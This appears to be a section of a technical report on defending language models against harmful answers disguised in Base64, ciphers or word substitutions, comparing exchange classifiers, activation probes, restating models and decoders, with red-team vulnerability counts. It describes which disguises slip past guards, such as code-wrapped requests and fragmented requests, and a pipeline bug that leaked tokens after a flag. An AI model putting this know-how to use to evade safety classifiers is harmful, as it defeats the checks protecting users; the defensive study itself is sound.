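Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with the prompt each time.

The exchange classifier helps most with word substitutions that get past output classifiers and decoders, because its input includes the agreement between the user and the model to use them. The researchers also found that requests split into fragments often became detectable once the model began to answer, because it put the fragments together in ways that resembled the ciphers in the training data.

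A reader can understand Base64 without seeing the request, but the context can still help. A harmful request in plain English may be enough for the classifier to block the exchange without reading the Base64. Context helps less if the request is vague or the harmful material comes from somewhere else, such as a file the model has been asked to convert.

Anthropic compared the systems by paying people to attack them. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table also includes two systems that use less compute, described below.

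| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

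The exchange classifier had less than half the vulnerability rate of the older pair, but its rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. If the systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this good for the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Attackers also found fewer strategies that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier. They found only one, after 100 hours, compared with four against the older pair, after 27 hours on average.

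The improvement may not come entirely from the added context. The older output classifier was a smaller model, while the exchange classifier used a model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the answers, which is why it needed 50% more compute. A larger model might catch more disguised answers even without seeing the request. The two systems also protected different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

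None of these figures shows how many vulnerabilities used a standard encoding. The systems could differ only in how they handle word substitutions and perform the same on Base64.

### Probes on the model's activations

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the compute needed in two steps. The first was the small screening classifier described earlier, about a third the size of the main one. Skilled attackers outside the paid programme still found strategies that worked on every question, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

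The later system uses a linear probe instead of the small classifier. The probe scores each token for harm based on the protected model's activations. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm, and gave most weight to the stretches with the highest scores. In live use, a running average smooths the scores.

A probe adds very little computation because the model has already produced the activations. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

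For the roughly 5.5% of exchanges that the probe escalated, the system combined the probe's score with a larger classifier's, at weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The two tended to make different mistakes, so together they did better than either alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added roughly 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The same announcement describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, but it is comparing that rate with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. The drop is about a third when measured from the older system's 0.073% in the table, and the exchange classifier refused even less. The reduction in compute is much clearer than the reduction in false alarms.

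Probes are promising for encoded answers because a model usually has to work out its answer before it can write it in Base64. If the model's activations represent the answer's content, a probe may detect the harm even though the text looks meaningless. Two studies suggest when this works, though neither tested encoded answers from an ordinary chatbot.

- *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on prompts in five ciphers. The probes were close to guessing while the model couldn't read the ciphers. Their AUROC, the chance that a harmful text scores higher than a harmless one, was about 60%. After the model had learned the ciphers, it rose to 98.85%.
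- Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, found that probes trained only on plain text were poor at detecting harm in ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training data brought a large improvement, and the probes then carried over to families they hadn't met.

*Segment-Level Coherence* and the study by Youstra and colleagues reach different conclusions about whether a probe needs ciphers in its training data, possibly because they used different probes and ciphers. An operator should assume that it does, since adding a few takes little work.

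If the probe works, its coverage grows with the model's abilities. A model normally can't write in an encoding it hasn't learned, and if it has learned one, it probably represents the content in a form that a probe could learn to find. A decoder covers new encodings only when someone adds them.

An exception is when a user asks a model to repeat a long Base64 string from a document. The model can copy it character by character without working out what it means, and its activations may contain nothing about the content, but a decoder would still recover it. Only a company that runs the model can read its activations, so an operator who buys access through an API can't add a probe but can use a decoder, which needs only the text.

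### Asking a model to restate the text

The remaining alternative is to have a language model rewrite the disguised text in plain language and pass the result to the guard. The decoder described earlier, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Blind, Not Weak*, does this for prompts.

Having a model restate requests in prose could undo disguises that no rule reverses, such as set theory, formal logic or a classical language, and it sharply reduced the success of most individual attacks. It failed mainly on requests wrapped in program code. On average, five guards blocked 97.4% of plain harmful requests and 43.4% of the same requests wrapped in code. After the model restated the code-wrapped requests in prose, the guards blocked only 18% to 27% of them.

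For Llama Guard 3, the lost warning sign was largely the code itself. The guard blocked 61% of harmless requests in the same wrapper, compared with 10% in plain language. It was reacting to how the requests looked, which happened to stop harmful ones too. An operator who gives the guard both the original and the decoded text should therefore expect some false alarms from the original.

The guard blocked more attacks when it received a more faithful copy. In the tests with pictures, WildGuard blocked 92% of attacks when it received an exact transcription, 69% when the model restated the request, and 42% when the model only reworded the transcription. The exact transcription also raised the false alarm rate the most, to 69% of harmless requests. A program that reverses Base64 always gives an exact copy. A summary of one or two sentences would suit answers even less than prompts, because the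 harm in an answer often lies in the quantities and steps that a summary leaves out.

The wording of the instruction also mattered. In one case, changing only the wording lowered the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 45% to 28%, but raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 63.5% to 78.5%. The whole system took 1.9 times as long as the guard alone and called the protected model 2.2 times as often.

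A model can restate encoded text only if it can decode it. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models in its test could decode ROT13, and that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters couldn't decode Base64 either. Large commercial models read Base64 well, but an operator who wants a cheap restating model may end up with one that decodes worse than a few lines of code.

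### Tests that combine a decoder with a trained classifier

Two of the studies described earlier measured the effect of adding a rule-based decoder to a classifier. The decoder helped Ahmed and colleagues' classifier a great deal, as it had not been trained on encoded prompts, but helped Yang and colleagues' guard very little once they had fine-tuned it on such prompts.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a different use of decoding, in a defence for AI agents that connect to outside tools. Its rule layer decodes seven formats, including Base64, ROT13, hexadecimal and HTML entities, then checks the input against 93 search patterns. The layer can apply ROT13 to everything because the patterns match particular phrases, which a wrongly decoded string will rarely contain. A filter for harmful answers has no such phrases to match.

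All three systems screen a model's inputs. Nobody appears to have measured what a decoder adds to output screening when placed in front of an exchange classifier or any other classifier trained on disguised text.

### What companies have deployed since mid-2026

Two recent deployments at Anthropic rely on trained models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which has run since June. After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. This takes little computation because the system reuses its calculations for the conversation and processes only the instruction and a few more tokens.

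Self-assessment is a natural fit for encoded answers, since a model that has just written something in Base64 is well placed to know what it wrote, but the published figures cover misuse in general. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is twenty times the refusal rate of the probe system and would be far too high for blocking. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* confirms that self-assessment only marks conversations for review, when the user already has the answer, and that separate safeguards do the blocking.

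The other deployment shows that updating a classifier can make it flag more harmless requests. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic brought the model back on July 1 with an improved classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the company admits that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A new decoding rule has much narrower side effects. For example, adding Base32 to a decoder changes the results only for answers that contain text that looks like Base32.

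### Cost, predictability and audit

| Method | Added computing | What happens with an unlisted or unfamiliar scheme | How an operator can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.2 ms for Base64, about 37 ms for the Caesar shifts | It misses the text | Encode known sentences and compare the results |
| Classifier trained on disguised text | 23.7% of the model's own cost in the 2025 system | It may recognise the form and block the text unread | Measure error rates on many examples |
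| Exchange classifier | 50% more than the older pair of classifiers | It may infer the content from the request | Measure error rates on whole conversations |
| Probe with a classifier behind it | About 1% of the model's own cost | It may work if the model can read the scheme | Measure error rates, with access to the activations |
| Restating by a language model | 1.9 times the time of a guard alone | It works if the restating model can read the scheme | Compare restatements with the originals |

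The probe system has removed most of the decoder's cost advantage, at least for companies that run their own models. Decoding is still easier to predict, because the same string always gives the same result. If the decoder misses a Base64 passage, a developer can trace the fault to a particular rule and fix it. A trained classifier may catch Base64 in one answer and miss it in the next, and developers can only learn how often this happens by testing it on many examples.

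Rules don't guarantee that the deployed system works as documented. In the layered defence for agents, the rule module inside the full pipeline produced different outputs from the standalone version with the same interface. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem with their classifiers. An error in the surrounding software let users receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Whichever method an operator uses, it has to test the whole system with encoded answers, from the model's first token to the user's screen.

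A decoder also helps human reviewers judge whether the filter was right to block an answer, because the record can include the decoded passage that triggered the block. A probe produces only a score. A model that restates the answer also produces readable text, but the reviewer then has to check whether the restatement is correct.

Operators who use a published guard have the most to gain from a decoder, because these guards miss nearly everything in Base64 and the operators usually can't retrain them or access the protected model's activations. For a company with an exchange classifier and probes, a decoder would mainly help with long encoded passages whose content the request doesn't reveal, and with harmless answers that the classifier might otherwise block just because they are encoded.
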